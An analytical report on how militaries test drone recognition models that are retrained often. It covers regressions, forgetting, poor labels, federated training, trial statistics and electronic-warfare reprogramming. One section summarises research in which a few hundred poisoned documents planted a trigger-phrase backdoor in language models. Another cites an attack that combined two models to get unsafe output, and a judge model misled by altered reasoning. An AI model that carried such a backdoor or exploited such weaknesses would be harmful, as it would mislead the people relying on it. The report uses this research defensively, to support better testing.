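Regressions can occur even when the data is good. In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) trained the same image-recognition model twice on the same pictures, changing only the random numbers from which training starts. Both versions scored 78.3 per cent, but they differed on 10.4 per cent of the test images. Replacing one with the other would therefore turn about 5 per cent of the images from right to wrong, with no gain in overall accuracy. Even when the group replaced an early model with a far more accurate one, 3 per cent of the images went from right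 to wrong. They call such cases negative flips, and they call the share of all test images affected the negative flip rate. In the example above, the rate is 4 per cent. Some later researchers divide by the number of images that the old version got right, which gives 4.4 per cent.

In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) found the same pattern in language models by asking successive versions of two small models 2,000 exam questions, ten times each. Llama 3.1 was 1.6 points more accurate than Llama 3 overall, but its answers were reliably better on 11.0 per cent of the questions and reliably worse on 10.3 per cent. It got better at law and worse at physics. Asking each question only once missed 42 per cent of the reliable changes. A vision model's answer can also change from one frame to the next as the drone moves, so a test with a single frame of each vehicle probably misses some changes too.

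Developers can reduce regressions during training. Yan and colleagues added a penalty for departing from the old model's output, with extra weight on the pictures the old model had got right. This cut the negative flip rate from 6.4 to 2.4 per cent and left overall accuracy almost unchanged. Combining many models cut the rate further, to 1.7 per cent, but needed about 15 times as many parameters, a serious drawback on a drone's small chip. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) summarises other approaches, which cap the negative flip rate during training or keep both versions running and choose between their answers.

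It is hard to tell which answers an update has broken. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for warning signs, such as low confidence in the new model or a large shift from the old model's output. Across six updates and six sets of questions, no sign worked everywhere. They also tried sending the riskiest tenth of the questions back to the old model. This also replaced some correct new answers with wrong ones, and only one of the three cases they discuss showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 points. So far there is no substitute for testing the updated model on labelled images.

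Ruling out all regressions prevents too many repairs. *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model* (Nakagawa, Tokumoto et al., 2025) describes an attempt to correct a Fujitsu model that classified car images. When no regressions were allowed on either the training or the test images, the method made very few repairs, sometimes one or none. Partly hidden cars were the hardest to correct without breaking something else, which is discouraging for anyone retraining a model to recognise vehicles under nets. Someone in the organisation therefore has to decide how many regressions to tolerate, and of what kind.

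None of these experiments involved a weapon, and even the Lancet-3's faulty lock-on is not a confirmed regression.

### Forgetting earlier conditions

Forgetting is a drop in a model's average performance on conditions it used to handle. It happens when developers retrain on recent footage alone, because retraining fits the model's parameters to that footage and may overwrite values it needed for other images. If developers retrain a model every week from May to September on footage of green fields, it may do badly in December's snow even though it coped with snow the previous winter.

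Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues (2025), in *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection*, studied the problem in software that detects malicious phone apps, where attackers also keep changing their methods. Developers can limit forgetting by mixing a sample of old examples into each round of training, or by penalising changes to the parameters that mattered most for those examples. Even with such methods, in the worst cases a new version missed 3 to 6 per cent of the malware that the previous one had caught. Adding the penalty that Yan and colleagues devised cut this by up to half. Ghiani and colleagues note that old malware stays dangerous because attackers reuse it with small changes. An enemy could likewise return to an old camouflage pattern that the other side's models no longer recognise.

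If retraining makes a model worse at handling winter footage, crews notice only when the snow returns, by which time several more versions may have gone out. Testers can catch the fault much earlier if they keep a separate test set for each condition, such as snow, night or nets, and run every new version on all of them, including those that are out of season. The fault can occur even in the Avengers team's small models, each trained for one kind of footage.

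### Footage that never comes back

Drones that the enemy jams or shoots down send back little video, and often none of the moment that matters. Suppose a brigade makes 100 flights over a quiet sector and 100 over a heavily jammed one. If 80 of the flights over the quiet sector return usable video and only 10 over the jammed sector do, the jammed sector accounts for half the flights but a ninth of the footage. Retraining will then improve the model mainly where it already worked. The model will probably still score well in tests, because testers tend to draw their images from the same footage. Kapusta and colleagues point out more generally that poor data limits testers' understanding of a system as well as the system itself.

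Video also contains little variety for its volume. Ten minutes of film of one parked tank yields thousands of nearly identical frames. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance that the US National Security Agency wrote with partners in four countries, warns that duplicates can skew a model and that near-duplicates are harder to find. If frames from one flight end up in both the training and test sets, the test partly measures what the model has memorised. Keeping all the footage from each flight in the same set avoids this.

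To see the gap in its footage, the brigade has to log every launch, including those that return no footage, and compare where its drones fly with where its training images come from. It can then fill the gap, for instance with footage from higher-flying reconnaissance drones or footage of captured vehicles under nets on a range. Heavy drone losses are well documented in Ukraine, but their effect on any particular model is not.

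### Labels made in haste

Footage can also arrive much faster than people can label it. Hale (2026) reported in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used* that the company Enabled Intelligence would train AI on 500,000 hours of drone video from the war. One person working 2,000 hours a year would need 250 years to watch it once.

Scattered labelling mistakes, such as an occasional wrong vehicle type, usually do limited harm because correct labels outnumber them. Consistent mistakes are worse. If everyone on a shift labels a certain type of farm lorry as an ammunition truck, the model will learn to do the same. If that shift also labels the test images, the test will count the error as a correct answer. The fault then shows up only when people outside the labelling team look at what the model has marked.

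Label errors also affect the comparison of the two versions above. If 3 per cent of the 1,000 test labels are wrong, 30 images are mislabelled, more than the 20 that separate the versions. Some of the 40 regressions may be images that the new version got right and the labeller got wrong. To estimate the error rate, a second person should label a sample without seeing the first set of labels. Someone should also re-examine the 100 images that only one version got right, which is manageable even in a hurried week. The NSA recommends that whoever changes a dataset sign the change, which would let a team trace a bad batch to the shift that made it.

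### Data that the enemy has shaped

Decoys can mislead the next version of a model as well as the current one. If a crew destroys a wooden gun and reports a real one, the footage enters the collection with the wrong label, and retraining teaches the model to identify such decoys as real guns. Correcting the label also carries a risk, because a model that learns to ignore decoys may ignore real guns that resemble them. A rise in attacks on decoys after an update would be a warning sign. The best check is to compare the label with another source, such as later reconnaissance, before using the footage for training.

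This kind of deception is likely to become more common. Trevithick (2026) reported in *Drones Are Creating New Opportunities For The U.S. Army* that deception was becoming a primary task for the Army's uncrewed systems. An update can also make a model easier to deceive. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) distinguishes the loss of correct answers from the loss of robustness, and an ordinary accuracy test can miss the latter. Testers therefore need to include decoys and camouflage in the data they use to compare versions.

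Poisoning goes further than decoys because the attacker alters training data to change what a model learns. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models on text that included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, designed to make the model produce gibberish after a certain phrase and behave normally otherwise. The attack failed with 100 documents, but 250 were enough for models of every size. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so those 250 documents made up only 0.00016 per cent of their training text. The researchers also trained finished models further on smaller datasets, which is closer to battlefield retraining, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data.

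Ordinary tests can easily miss such a fault because the model behaves normally until the phrase appears. Adding clean data is not a dependable defence either. The NSA suggests outnumbering the poisoned examples with clean ones when the poisoned examples are few, but in these experiments a few hundred poisoned examples were effective among millions of clean documents. Further training on clean text weakened a similar attack only slowly.

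It is uncertain how far this applies to a vehicle detector. Souly and colleagues worked with language models and assumed an attacker who could write whole documents. On a battlefield, the enemy has some control over what the camera records but usually none over the label, unless it has infiltrated the labelling team or taken over a unit's account. A more ordinary danger is that a developer builds on somebody else's model without knowing that its training data was compromised. The NSA also warns about this, and Ukrainian engineers often build on other people's models.

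In war, the speed of a change in the data is a poor guide to whether it comes from an attack or from ordinary distribution shift. The NSA's rule of thumb is that gradual change suggests shift and abrupt change suggests an attack, but a new kind of net can spread along the front in weeks without any tampering, and a patient attacker would avoid sudden changes. The agency's advice on records is more useful. It recommends fresh verification whenever new data goes into the model, and a log that nobody can rewrite of where each item came from and who changed it. With such a log, an organisation that discovers a bad source can remove everything that came from it and retrain.

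### Models that learn from their own output

A model can also influence which data its next version learns from. Suppose a reconnaissance team saves only the clips in which the model marks something, and the model marks 60 out of 100 vehicles under nets. The next version trains on those 60, and the 40 that the model missed never reach a labeller. If testers use the same clips, the old version will appear to detect every vehicle, when its real rate is 60 per cent. A model's mistakes also become training data when software proposes labels and tired people accept them, and the file does not show that a machine made those labels.

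Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Skill Recertification Across Model Changes*, studied a related problem in software that finds buttons on a computer screen by zooming in on parts of it. They tested a shortcut for checking whether zooming still helped after a change of model, which was to give the new model the close-ups that the old model had chosen instead of letting it choose its own. This check underestimated the new model mainly when none of the old model's close-ups contained the target, which happened in 4 to 18 per cent of tasks. No zooming routine went from helpful to harmful, or the reverse, in their tests, so the experiment does not show whether the check would detect such a change.

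For military models, the danger of retraining on their own labels is inferred from how teams collect data. The warning sign is a test score that keeps rising while crews report the same misses. To break the loop, people have to label a random sample of all the footage from scratch, including clips in which the module marked nothing. The record should also state whether a person or a model produced each label.

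### Training across units without pooling the footage

Some units cannot send their footage to a central collection because it is secret or their connection is too slow. Federated learning still lets them contribute to a shared model. *Potentials and Pitfalls of Applying Federated Learning in Hardware Assurance* (2026) describes a version in which a server sends the current model to a group of participants. Each participant trains it on its own data and returns only the parameter changes, which the server combines into a new shared model before the next round. Thomas (2026) writes in *Synthetic and federated training* that militaries are increasingly considering real-time battlefield learning for drones.

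Sherpa.ai's *Federated Learning for Object Detection* (2026) tested the accuracy of federated training on drone images of seven kinds of military object, divided unevenly among four simulated drones. Sherpa.ai has its own platform for such training. On a scale where 1 is perfect detection, the company's best model averaged 0.47 when each drone trained alone, 0.71 with federated training and 0.73 with all the images pooled. The gap between pooled and federated training was larger for radars, which scored 0.68 with pooled images and 0.60 with federated training. The simulated drones were cloud computers with fixed sets of images, and the company did not test what happens when one participant has bad data or when updates continue for months.

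Federated training makes the cause of an error harder to find. With pooled data, developers who learn that the new version wrongly marks farm lorries can search the collection for the images responsible, correct the labels and retrain. In a federated system, the server has only parameters. Its operators may notice that one unit's contribution is unusual, but they cannot tell whether the unit has mislabelled some lorries, met a new vehicle or suffered an intrusion. To find out, they would need the images, which are held on the unit's computers and may have been lost with them. Removing a bad contribution is also difficult, because every later round started from a model that included it. The developers would have to return to an earlier version and repeat the later rounds, possibly with units that no longer have their footage.

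An army that trains a model this way therefore needs good records in many places instead of one. Each unit has to record the images, labels and labellers behind every contribution, and the server has to store each contribution and each version of the model. Units must still share some footage so that an outside tester has real images to test the model on. Otherwise only the people who trained the shared model can check it.

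## How much testing fits between two updates?

An outside tester needs time as well as real images and a new version to try on them. Any claim that an error is rare requires a minimum number of trials, and a two-week adaptation cycle allows slightly fewer than are needed to support a claimed error rate of 1 per cent. Other ways of gathering evidence are faster, but none fully replaces live trials.

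### How many trials a claim needs

Suppose a release authority wants to know whether the vehicle module makes a serious error, such as locking on to a civilian bus, in fewer than 1 per cent of attacks. Ten trials without the error would be weak evidence, because a module that makes it 1 per cent of the time would still pass all ten about 90 per cent of the time. Testers have to run enough error-free trials that a module with a 1 per cent error rate would be unlikely to pass them all.

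Call the error rate that they want to rule out p. A module with exactly that rate passes one trial with probability 1 − p, and passes n independent trials in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. If the authority wants confidence C, this second probability must be no higher than 1 − C:

(1 − p)^n ≤ 1 − C

Now take the logarithm of both sides and divide by ln(1 − p). That number is negative, so the inequality changes direction, and the smallest sufficient number of trials is

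n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p), rounded up.

To show with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below 1 per cent, the testers need 299 trials without a failure, because ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) is 298.1. To show that it is below 0.1 per cent, they need 2,995. The last column of the table assumes 40 trials a day.

| Error rate to rule out | Trials for 90% confidence | Trials for 95% | Trials for 99% | Days of testing for 95% |
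|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | 59 | 90 | 2 |
| 1% | 230 | 299 | 459 | 8 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 75 |

Ruling out a rate ten times lower takes about ten times as many trials, but raising confidence from 95 to 99 per cent takes only about 50 per cent more.

The confidence figure describes how reliably the test fails modules that are at or over the limit. A module with an error rate of 1 per cent or more will pass 299 trials at most 5 per cent of the time. If a force tested 26 versions a year and all of them were just over the limit, it would still pass one or two on average. The test also fails many modules that are within the limit. A module with a true error rate of 0.5 per cent, half the limit, passes only 22 per cent of the time, and one with a rate of 0.1 per cent fails about one time in four. Developers therefore have to get the error rate far below the limit to pass reliably.

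Makers of driverless cars have the same problem on a larger scale. According to *Certified Control* (2021), a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles to show with 95 per cent confidence that it kills fewer people than human drivers, who cause roughly one death per 100 million miles. Waymo had driven 20 million miles at the time.

### Independent and representative trials

The formula holds only if the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one does not change the odds of the next. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, give several reasons to doubt this for software. Difficult conditions persist and cause clusters of failures, and a first error can corrupt the software's internal state and make a second more likely.

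Successes can cluster too. Suppose the testers make four flights a day, with ten approaches to the same parked truck on each. If all ten approaches in a flight always ended the same way, the day's 40 trials would count as only four independent ones. A week of testing would then provide 28, enough to rule out an error rate of about 10 per cent. Salako and Zhao found scenarios in which a run without failures justifies less confidence than a run with some. One possible explanation is that an unbroken run may mean either that the software is reliable or that the trials were too alike, while a few isolated failures suggest that failures do not cluster.

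The trials must also represent real use. If a tenth of missions take place at dusk but all the trials take place at noon, the module could fail on half the dusk missions, which is an overall error rate of at least 5 per cent, and still pass every trial, however many the testers run. An enemy that notices which nets defeat the module will also use more of them, so the error rate at the front can rise above the rate on the range even if the trials were a fair sample at the time.

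### Two weeks in practice

Suppose a force releases a new version of the module every two weeks. Collecting and labelling footage, retraining the module and distributing it take seven days, and testers can run 40 live trials a day in the other seven. That makes 280 trials, 19 short of the 299 needed for the 1 per cent claim.

With no failures, 280 trials fall just short of supporting the original claim. They give 94 per cent confidence in an error rate below 1 per cent, or 95 per cent confidence in a rate below 1.1 per cent. If the force saved one day on labelling or distribution, it could run 320 trials and support the claim. Spending on faster labelling may therefore improve safety as much as spending on the test range.

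However, this schedule works only if no trial fails. If one does, the testers need 473 trials in total to support the same claim, which takes twelve days at their usual rate. Salako and Zhao, who use a more cautious statistical method, also found that each additional failure greatly increases the testing required. The developers might prefer to correct the fault, but the corrected model is a new version, so the count starts again. If the failure occurs on the fifth day and the correction is ready that evening, the last two days allow 80 trials, which can only rule out error rates above about 3.7 per cent.

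One cycle has too few test days to support claims about rarer errors. Testing for an error rate of 0.1 per cent would take 75 days, or all the test days in nearly eleven cycles. Yet that rate still means ten errors in every 10,000 attacks, which could matter a great deal if the error is an attack on a bus. And if the enemy forces a change every week, as in the contest between drones and interceptors, the preparatory work takes up the whole cycle and leaves no days for testing. Air forces have long worked to similar deadlines with threat data for aircraft.

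### Counting trials of earlier versions

A force that runs 280 trials on each version will have run 3,080 after eleven cycles. That is enough for the 0.1 per cent claim, but the force can validly combine the trials only if no version was worse than the one before it.

Retraining gives no such assurance, because any new version may bring regressions. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) points out that a driverless car's failure rate can fall over many versions without every update being an improvement. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) concludes that data from earlier versions probably cannot support any reliability claim for a machine-learned component, because nobody can explain the models well enough.

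Still, discarding thousands of trials seems wasteful. Engineers have long used an old machine's record to assess its replacement, but in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) note that this is harder with software. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) propose counting old evidence in part. Their example is a driverless car that has operated in a city in winter and will now operate there in summer. An assessor is 90 per cent confident that summer is no more dangerous, partly because adverse conditions make up 9 per cent of summer scenarios and 14 per cent of winter ones. On these illustrative numbers, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure can replace about 120 summer ones. Further winter driving adds less and less, because the assessor's doubt about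 the comparison limits how much winter evidence can count.

The car's software stays the same in this example, and the group leaves software updates to future work. For a retrained module, the assessor would need some reason to be 90 per cent confident that the new version is no worse than the old one. The test is meant to find out whether it is worse, so the argument risks becoming circular.

Reusing old test results is easier to justify when an update leaves the relevant part alone. If only the radio code has changed, and the recognition model still receives the same pictures, the old recognition trials remain valid and the testers can spend the week on the radio. A change to the camera code would make those trials invalid. *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (2025) turns this reasoning into a formal procedure. An analyst identifies which parts of the old assurance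 case survive the change, then works upwards from each piece of evidence to the main claim and marks every goal that has lost its support. This requires an exact description of what changed. Engineers can usually provide one for code, but a list of a model's altered parameters does not describe how its behaviour has changed.

Incremental certification, which means certifying only what has changed, is not yet routine in defence. *Software-Defined Defence* (Sofia, Mendez and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from a German research institute, schedules demonstrations of it for 2027 to 2029.

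### Stored tests and simulators

The easiest additional evidence to obtain comes from a regression suite, a stored set of cases on which testers run every new version. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the US Air Force, treats regression testing as a requirement whenever a force retrains a model in the field. A computer can process 3,000 stored images in minutes, which is in principle enough for the 0.1 per cent claim. But the images show last month's vehicles and nets, often from the same few flights, and developers who see every score may fit their models to the stored images. A regression suite is therefore a good way to find out whether an update has broken something, but it does not give a reliable estimate of the error rate at the front.

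Simulators can produce many new situations. Browne and Bailey (2025) write in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* that a military AI system may need thousands of simulated sorties or test cases before anyone can have statistical confidence in it. The results apply to real flights only to the extent that the simulator reproduces real flight conditions. The best-known example of a gap between simulation and real flight comes from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, which trained software agents to fly dogfights.

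In simulation, the software easily beat a human pilot. When it flew a real aircraft, a test pilot was on board and could switch it off. Josh Wallin, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, told an audience that many of the new behaviours developers had found exciting in simulation led test pilots to switch the software off, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. It is unclear from Wallin's account whether the manoeuvres were dangerous or only alarming. Either way, the test ended early and the developers lost the data they wanted. The simulation could not show what a pilot on board would tolerate. Wallin concluded that operators should be involved from the start of development.

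### What the X-62A flights can show

The aircraft was the X-62A, a modified F-16. According to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), developers loaded their software into it in early December 2022 and made several flights over a few days. Edwards Air Force Base, where the flights took place, reports a programme total of 21 test flights and more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software. DefenseScoop (2024) gives the same figures, but this is weak confirmation because it took the number of flights from a Defense Department announcement. It reports that the flights took place between December 2022 and September 2023.

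On average, the programme changed almost 5,000 lines of code per flight and flew about twice a month. This is a fast pace, but the number of changed lines does not show how many versions flew or how much the learned part of the software changed. Even if all 21 flights were free of serious errors, they would rule out only error rates above about 13 per cent per flight, and only if the software had stayed the same throughout. The flights were enough for the programme's aim, which was to show that such software could fly a fighter at all.

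DefenseScoop reported that the aircraft later made 27 autonomous intercepts in eight flights. Running several trials per flight yields more data from an expensive aircraft, but trials that share the same weather, crew and software state are less likely to be independent.

The developers could change the software so often because of a safety trip system separate from the AI agents. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory said the team could fly an agent, update it with the flight data and fly the new version within hours, without raising airworthiness or safety problems. Such a system does not depend on which version of the agent is flying, so the evidence for it still holds after each update.

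The Defense Science Board, a committee of outside experts who advise the Pentagon, applies a similar idea to software in general in its *Report on Test and Evaluation* (2024). It recommends separating safety-critical functions from the rest, so that the rest can change quickly while the critical functions get more intensive testing. For the vehicle module, a separate program could block any attack outside a permitted area or without an operator's confirmation, whatever the model recommends.

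Such limits work only for what the system can measure without the model. No simple rule can prevent attacks on civilian buses if the model is the only component that can recognise a bus. A geographical limit depends on navigation, which the enemy may be jamming. The Defense Science Board points out that the limits also need their own tests before the system enters service.

### Evidence from real missions

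A force can also run a new version silently alongside the old one. Both process the same video, but only the old version acts, and developers later compare what it did with what the new one would have done. A busy reconnaissance unit might collect 299 encounters with vehicles in a day, under real conditions and with no risk from the new version, but somebody still has to establish what the vehicles were. A small drone may not have room for two models on its chip, and an attack drone usually destroys its records when it explodes. Silent running also cannot show what would have happened next if the new version had been steering, because the drone would have turned elsewhere and the camera would have filmed something different.

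In a staged release, a few units receive the new version first, and others follow if it does well. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a method called confidence bootstrapping, in which the operator of a driverless fleet ties each stage of deployment to a statistical bound on safe operation. Exposure is small at first and grows as the clean record gets longer. The first units, and any civilians near them, bear more of the risk. Their sector may also be easier than the sectors that receive the update next. In a two-week cycle, each day spent on the first stage also leaves the other units one day less to use the update before the enemy adapts again.

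Monitoring continues after the full release, though even good monitoring detects errors only after they have happened. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) suggests light monitoring between fuller test campaigns, which would suit a force that cannot run a full campaign every fortnight. The Defense Science Board wants AI systems to alert their operators when they meet data unlike anything in their training. This helps with new nets or snow, but a farm lorry that looks exactly like a military truck will not trigger the alert. Richard and colleagues warn that monitoring can also miss a slow decline if the software keeps updating its baseline for normal behaviour, so they recommend a fixed reference alongside it.

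### Agents and the age of evidence

A release authority has to combine these kinds of evidence in an assurance case. For the module, the claim might be that at most one in twenty of the marks it makes by day over open country is false. The evidence would be the 280 trials and the regression suite results. The argument would explain why trials on a range in May, with a particular camera, apply to a brigade at the front in June. Without that argument, the test results don't give the authority good reason to believe the claim.

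Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented testing practices and identified eight assumptions that such arguments usually depend on. They conclude that AI agents weaken all eight.

| Assumption behind established tests | How an agent weakens it |
|---|---|
| Testers can sort possible behaviour into classes and sample each class | Two orders to move a unit may look alike, but one leaves the main force unprotected |
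| Testers know the inputs in advance | The agent chooses which sources to consult while it works |
| The connected tools and services stay the same | New tools or other agents can join after the test |
| Repeated trials sample one stable process | Each step depends on the last, so small differences grow |
| Results remain valid until somebody declares a change | Memory alters behaviour under the same version number |
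| The objective stays fixed | The agent sets and reorders its own intermediate goals |
| Tested parts remain predictable when combined | One agent's input is another agent's output |
| A human operator can supervise the system | Decisions arrive faster, with less time to check each one |

The trial formula depends on at least three of these assumptions, because it requires known inputs, a stable process and results that remain valid. If an agent's memory changes during the test week, the 280 trials may not all test the same system. There is also some experimental evidence against the assumption about combined parts. In a study that Richard and colleagues cite, an attacker obtained unsafe output 43 per cent of the time by combining two language models, each of which complied less than 3 per cent of the time when attacked alone. The review covers public documents, mostly from the US, Britain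 and NATO, so secret programmes may already have better methods.

The group proposes making narrower claims and letting the evidence expire. When testers cannot produce evidence for part of a claim, somebody should take responsibility for the remaining uncertainty, and the approval should state the conditions under which it lapses. This would be useful for simpler systems too. Browne and Bailey observe that an AI system can be ready when deployed and later become "un-ready", and *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* recommends that every reliability claim name the version, the conditions of use and the changes that require a new assessment. The record for the module might state that 280 clean trials cover version eight with one type of camera, by day and without snow. It might add that the result lapses on retraining, a change of camera code, the first snowfall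 or 1 November, whichever comes first, and name the officer who must then decide what to do.

A declared change is easy to add to such a record. Testers can detect undeclared changes in an agent by keeping a frozen copy of the system they tested, giving it a sample of the inputs that the fielded system receives, and comparing how the two respond. Richard and colleagues consider it a primary unsolved problem to decide how large a difference should trigger a new test or a rollback. In wartime, a system cannot always be withdrawn on its expiry date, because the enemy may already have beaten the older version. The date at least requires somebody to decide what to do, and the officer might instead narrow the permitted use, for example to areas without civilian traffic, until new trials are complete.

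### Two American plans for continuous testing

The Department of Defense guidebook of 2025 states that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, and that rapid changes of configuration make it harder to generalise from any particular test. Its remedies mostly concern test teams, which should join projects early, insist on testable requirements, and supplement trials with formal methods. These methods use mathematics to prove that a component always stays within certain bounds. A proof can replace thousands of trials for a narrow property, but nobody can yet define "recognises civilian vehicles" precisely enough to prove it.

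The Defense Science Board's report, published six months earlier, focuses more on how the Pentagon organises testing. The Board wants testing to start before a programme formally exists and continue through training and operations, with data from fielded systems stored in a shared repository. It found that a process built around a few large milestones was delaying software, and that no weapon programme was yet using the purchasing route designed for software. Both documents call for continuous testing, and the Board also insists that digital models will not remove the need for live trials. But continuous testing requires staff between milestones as well as at them, and the Pentagon has since cut its testing staff.

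The Defense Science Board also matches the tester's role to the speed of the updates. When updates are infrequent, human testers can check each one. When an enemy forces changes within days or hours, as roadside bomb makers once did with the jammers used against them, most of the testing is automated and a human tester reviews the overall results. When electronic warfare equipment adapts during an engagement, testers have no time to check the changes, so they have to examine the equipment's limits in advance.

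This scheme is sensible, but the Board's example of infrequent updates, software that recognises major military vehicles, does not suit Ukraine. The Board chose it because the vehicles and the sensors seldom change. In Ukraine the vehicles may stay the same for years, but the nets, decoys and cameras do not, so a module used there belongs in the middle group and depends on automated testing. Automated testing works well for labelled images, because a program only has to compare the module's answers with the labels. It is much less dependable for agents, whose work often has no single correct answer, so testers may use another language model as the judge. In one experiment cited by Richard and colleagues, changing an agent's written reasoning but not its actions raised the judge's false-positive rate by up to 90 per cent.

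## How have air forces kept rapid electronic warfare updates under control?

Since the 1960s the US Air Force has updated its aircraft at short notice whenever an enemy changed its radars or jammers. It controls these updates mainly by separating threat data, which engineers can change quickly, from program code, which they have to retest at length. Commanders outside the engineering team decide whether a change goes into use. The process has been much slower than its official targets. Separating data from code is also hard to reproduce in a learned model.

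### From an unfamiliar signal to a loaded aircraft

A radar warning receiver shows a pilot which radars are transmitting nearby. It measures features of each signal, such as its frequency and the length of its pulses, and searches the mission data file for a radar that matches. Operators once did this by leafing through tables. *Outsmarting Agile Adversaries in the Electromagnetic Spectrum* (Vedula, Tingstad and colleagues, 2023), a study by the research organisation RAND, calls this matching a memory game. If the enemy introduces a new radar or changes the signal of an existing one, the receiver may find no match or the wrong one.

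The Department of the Air Force's *Electromagnetic Warfare Integrated Reprogramming* (2026) is a 2021 manual with a new supplement for a fighter wing in South Korea. It divides the response to a change into four stages: detecting the change, determining its impact, reprogramming the equipment and delivering the result. If a pilot in that wing reports that the aircraft's receiver has misidentified a radar, the wing's electronic warfare officer sends a change request to higher headquarters. For fighters, Air Combat Command judges whether the request is valid, ranks it against others and assigns it to a reprogramming centre.

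The 453rd Electronic Warfare Squadron in Texas can detect some changes without a pilot's report by searching intelligence data for signals that differ from those on file. The reprogramming centre can ask the National Security Agency or an intelligence centre whether a radar has really changed, but it starts work without waiting for the answer. Some of that work will be wasted, but starting early saves days when the change is real.

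The centre's engineers analyse how the change affects the aircraft's equipment and test the effect in a laboratory. They may recommend new data, code or hardware, different tactics, or no action. They also tell the affected units what is wrong and suggest interim tactics, so crews have some protection before a new file exists. A drone unit could receive the same kind of warning while developers retrain its recognition module.

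Squadrons of the 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing in Florida write and test the new data file for most combat aircraft. For most types, an office in Georgia maintains the flight program, the code that runs on the aircraft's computer. The 57th Intelligence Squadron supplies data on American and commercial transmitters, which the file also has to cover because a receiver with only hostile radars on file could mistake a friendly or civilian signal for a threat.

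The centre then sends the units a message explaining the effects of loading or not loading the new file. Air Combat Command or another major command can authorise the change, which allows units to load the file but does not require them to. A commander at the unit, advised by the electronic warfare officer, normally makes the final decision. Maintenance staff load the file, and within 72 hours of finishing, the unit reports what it has loaded and any problems. Headquarters therefore knows which version each unit has, whereas nobody knows which version most Ukrainian drones have.

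The same centre writes and tests the data, so its testing is not independent. The main outside check is that the centre must convince a command that did not write the file, although managers responsible for each aircraft type also evaluate software before release.

A large permanent organisation does this work. The Air Force created the 350th wing in 2021 after a study of its electronic warfare problems, and the wing's commander, Colonel Larry Fenner, told Breaking Defense (2025) that demand was "nonstop". His predecessor, Colonel Josh Koslov, said in AFA's *Warfighters in Action Col. Koslov* (2023) that one group in the wing served 27 countries and reprogrammed more than 70 types of platform, including every F-35 in the world.

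### Why data can change faster than code

A mission data file contains values that engineers enter in fields defined by the flight program, such as a radar's frequency range and the response to it. Engineers can enter a new radar or select a different existing response, but they can't add a response that the code does not contain. Vedula and colleagues write that a data file cannot express threats or responses outside the domain for which the file and its code were designed. Testers who have examined the code therefore know what kinds of behaviour a new file can produce. A bad entry may cause a false warning, but it should not affect the flight controls.

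The Department of the Air Force makes this distinction in its rules. A change to mission data alone does not count as a modification of the aircraft, so it requires no modification proposal. A new flight program normally needs a formal technical order, and engineers must always test the program with its supporting ground equipment.

However, an update that stays within the permitted domain can still be wrong. Suppose an engineer widens the frequency range for a hostile radar because the enemy has started to vary it. The wider range may now overlap with that of a civilian weather radar, and the receiver may report the weather radar as a threat. The file is dangerous even though every value in it is permitted. Vedula and colleagues therefore say that engineers must fully validate a data file before aircraft use it, although the separation limits what can go wrong and makes the checking much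 shorter.

Changes to code can have much wider effects. *F-35 Lightning II*, the annual report by the Pentagon's chief weapons tester (the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, or DOT&E), covers the year to September 2025. It describes one flight software release for which the programme planned three test versions and needed at least 13. Testers halted operational tests for eight months in 2024 because the software was unstable and had critical faults. The programme had planned to release it in March 2023, but front-line units still did not have it two and a half years later.

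During the year, testers filed 17 deficiency reports on this software, six of them in the most severe category. Many were regressions, which DOT&E took as a sign of inadequate integration and regression testing. In a separate assessment, DOT&E had already concluded that the F-35's process for delivering software continuously was "not working". An air force could not keep up with new enemy radars if it had to go through this process for each one.

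### Routine, urgent and emergency changes

Each request has one of three priorities, which determine who drops other work and for how long.

| Priority | Typical reason | How the centre works | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | Combat, or a fault that could cause deaths or seriously threaten national security | Around the clock, with all other work stopped | Release within 24 hours |
| Urgent | A crisis, or a fault that seriously threatens the mission | In normal hours, ahead of everything except emergencies | With the units within 72 hours, but negotiable |
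| Routine | A minor fault in equipment that will probably still respond correctly | As part of the next scheduled update | A date set by the authorising command |

The emergency and urgent targets run from when someone validates the need for a change, so they exclude the time taken to notice the radar. After delivery, the unit still has to load the change. The wing in South Korea allows itself 120 days to load a routine change on all its aircraft. Another wing, the 442nd, has a supplement to the same Department of the Air Force manual that sets a standard of two hours from local approval to the first reprogrammed system.

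Emergency releases are faster mainly because people work on nothing else, but also because engineers postpone one set of tests. Before a routine or urgent release, engineers check that the new data works with the ground equipment that technicians use to load and inspect it. In an emergency, they release the data first and run these checks afterwards. If the equipment then reports a false fault, the centre tells maintenance crews to ignore it. The rules still require a test of the data itself, but they accept "critical analysis" instead of a simulation or a run on real hardware, so in the most hurried case engineers may test the data only by reasoning about it.

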